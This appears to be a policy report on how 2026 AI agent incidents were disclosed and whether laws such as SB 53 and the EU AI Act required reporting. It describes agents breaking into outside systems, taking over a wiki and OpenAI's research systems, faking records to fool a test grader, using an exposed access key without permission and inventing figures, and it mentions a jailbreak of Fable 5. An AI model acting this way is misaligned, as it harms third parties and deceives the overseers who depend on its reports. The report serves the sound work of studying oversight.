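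OpenAI might never have started the review that found the Australian break-in if Hugging Face had not noticed and announced its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, would support a legal duty to report breaches, and was reviewing its tests back to November 2025.

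### Who revealed the other cases

Luck played a large part in how the public learned about the agent incidents of 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When authorities learned | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Government |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Victim, then OpenAI |
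| Takeover of a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the news reports | No report known | Early September | Journalists |
| Use of an exposed access key | By 25 May | 25 May | No report known | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | By late July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |

It is unclear whether OpenAI told the US government about the Hugging Face attack in July. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's cyber office had replied by publication. OpenAI said that month that it was notifying the owners of other affected services directly.

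The wiki case shows that whether a company discloses an incident can depend on how it defines one. A large group of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, much like the later attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI explained that it did not consider the takeover a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

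On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. In one, a model was asked about a Californian county's finances. It used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made some up. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May, 114 days before OpenAI disclosed the case.

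Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that it set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify third parties. The cases most likely to have an outside victim therefore have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. The post also did not mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about six days earlier.

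The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened, as OpenAI did. Many other incidents may remain undisclosed, and we can't infer how many from the known cases.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

Reporting laws are meant to make disclosure depend less on luck. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours.

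Under the EU AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system depends on the harm. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for these models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code sets more exact deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach in which a company's model was involved.

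No regulator appears to have said publicly whether the Hugging Face attack met any of these definitions. The most likely answers are:

| Rule | Closest fit | Was the attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe | Arguable, but probably not |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same, and the law was not yet in force |
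| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol's part |

The other three kinds of incident in SB 53 are easy to exclude because they require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

The deception clause comes closer to applying because the agents' goal was to fool the test's automated grader, and they had faked some records. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. It is less clear that a grader counts as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

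The code of practice is the best fit for the attack, but the AI Act regulates only models that companies put on the market. That would probably exclude the research model behind most of the attack but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI probably had a duty to report. It could still have argued that the breach was not serious enough to require a report.

The Medicare breach would be even harder to fit into SB 53. If the law had covered it anyway, and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. New York's deadline would have been 15 August. But the report would have gone to an office in California rather than to the Australian government, and California plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. A reporting law can therefore inform a regulator without informing the victim or the public.

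### What other industries do

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They find that few systems both help an industry learn from failures and hold companies accountable for them. A company is less likely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine it. They suggest that AI may need two systems, a voluntary one for sharing lessons and a separate one that can lead to audits.

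Australia's response shows why investigating wrongdoing and encouraging disclosure conflict. The taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime in the Medicare breach, a reasonable question after a break-in. But another company that makes a similar discovery may now consult its lawyers before telling the victim. Nathaniel Moran's federal bill is meant to reduce this problem by limiting how the government can use a report against the company that sent it.

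Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. One study they cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the agency. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

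The comparison with aviation has limits. A bird strike usually has several witnesses who work for different organisations. The wiki takeover left traces on a public site, but most of the people who knew whose agents were responsible worked for OpenAI. In such cases, collecting reports from more people would help only if the company's own employees were willing to submit them.

### Harm that builds up gradually

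In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should. They designed a series of eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The tests worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events.

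For example, at the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rank only as moderate harm, while millions together would rank as severe or catastrophic. They also considered the roughly 500,000 people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. Each conversation may not be serious enough to report on its own, and the problem has no clear start or end.

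SB 53 and the EU AI Act treat incidents one at a time and have no working method for adding them up. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies constantly measure the rate and report an abnormal rise, as banks already do with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on what to count. Otherwise each would set its own baseline, and a company with a high normal rate might never have to report anything.

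This diagnosis is useful, but the study is small and many of its classifications were matters of judgement. Neither the Grok images nor the mental health cases reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm on the researchers' more exact scale, although the overall framework still escalated both. The framework also dismissed OpenAI's failure to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting because the AI system had not caused the violence, even though that failure led Canadian ministers to summon the company.

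Gomez and colleagues' strongest argument for mandatory reporting is that AI companies see most of the early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, while the officials who could judge the danger don't see the signs at all. They would therefore require immediate reports of a few especially dangerous events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

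### Models that outsiders never see

The agent cases became known partly because the agents reached other organizations' systems. A model that a company uses only internally could sabotage research, deceive its developers or take over the company's servers without any outsider noticing. This concern is realistic because OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's research systems in July. Hugging Face would have had nothing to report if the agents had stopped there.

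SB 53 gives California limited information about such models by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a summary depends on what the company has noticed, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Employees can be a better source, as the wiki case suggests, if they know about the problem and are willing to speak. The outside evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic promised to embed could also help if they are free to tell a government what they find.

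A stolen model would be even harder to monitor. The thief could run it without the developer's safeguards and would have no reason to report a failure. The developer might detect the theft but would not see what the model did afterwards. Even so, under SB 53's clause on stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a company must tell California about a theft only if it results in actual harm, however dangerous the model is. Sidhu and colleagues say the harm must be death or bodily injury, while Gomez and colleagues also include property damage. The EU code is stricter, since it counts the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach that companies must report within five days.

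### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for a public incident. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, applied even to the company's foreign employees, and led Anthropic to disable both models for all customers.

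Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, but said they had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. In its view, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other companies' public models could also do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

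An official at the UK AI Security Institute had already posted publicly on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would defeat the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the post as a possible cause, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a private warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. The warning is the better explanation because it fits both Anthropic's account and later reporting.

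The order shows that a hidden danger can change policy if someone tells an official who has the power to act. It may even change policy faster than a public one, because officials don't have to wait for public pressure. In Wei and Heim's terms, the jailbreak was an "issue", a flaw that could lead to an incident, rather than an incident itself. No public incident described here led the US government to restrict a model so quickly or so severely.

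Because the evidence was secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the Commerce Department's order had prevented serious harm or was an overreaction to a minor flaw. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The quick reversal fits Anthropic's claim that the order was a misunderstanding, but the two sides could also have settled a real concern in private. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company published the order the day it arrived, and the public dispute that followed probably prompted the AI Kill Switch Act.

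### Ratings

| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Australia's taskforce | Triggered | High |
| Medicare breach | Australia's AI safety legislation, planned for 2027 | Cited | Low; the taskforce's findings may shape the text |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's promise to notify affected organisations immediately | Triggered | Fairly high |
| Reports on the German wiki | OpenAI's reporting framework | Accelerated | Moderate; it had published some findings before |
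| Private warning about Fable 5 | US order of June 2026 | Triggered | Fairly high; not a public incident |
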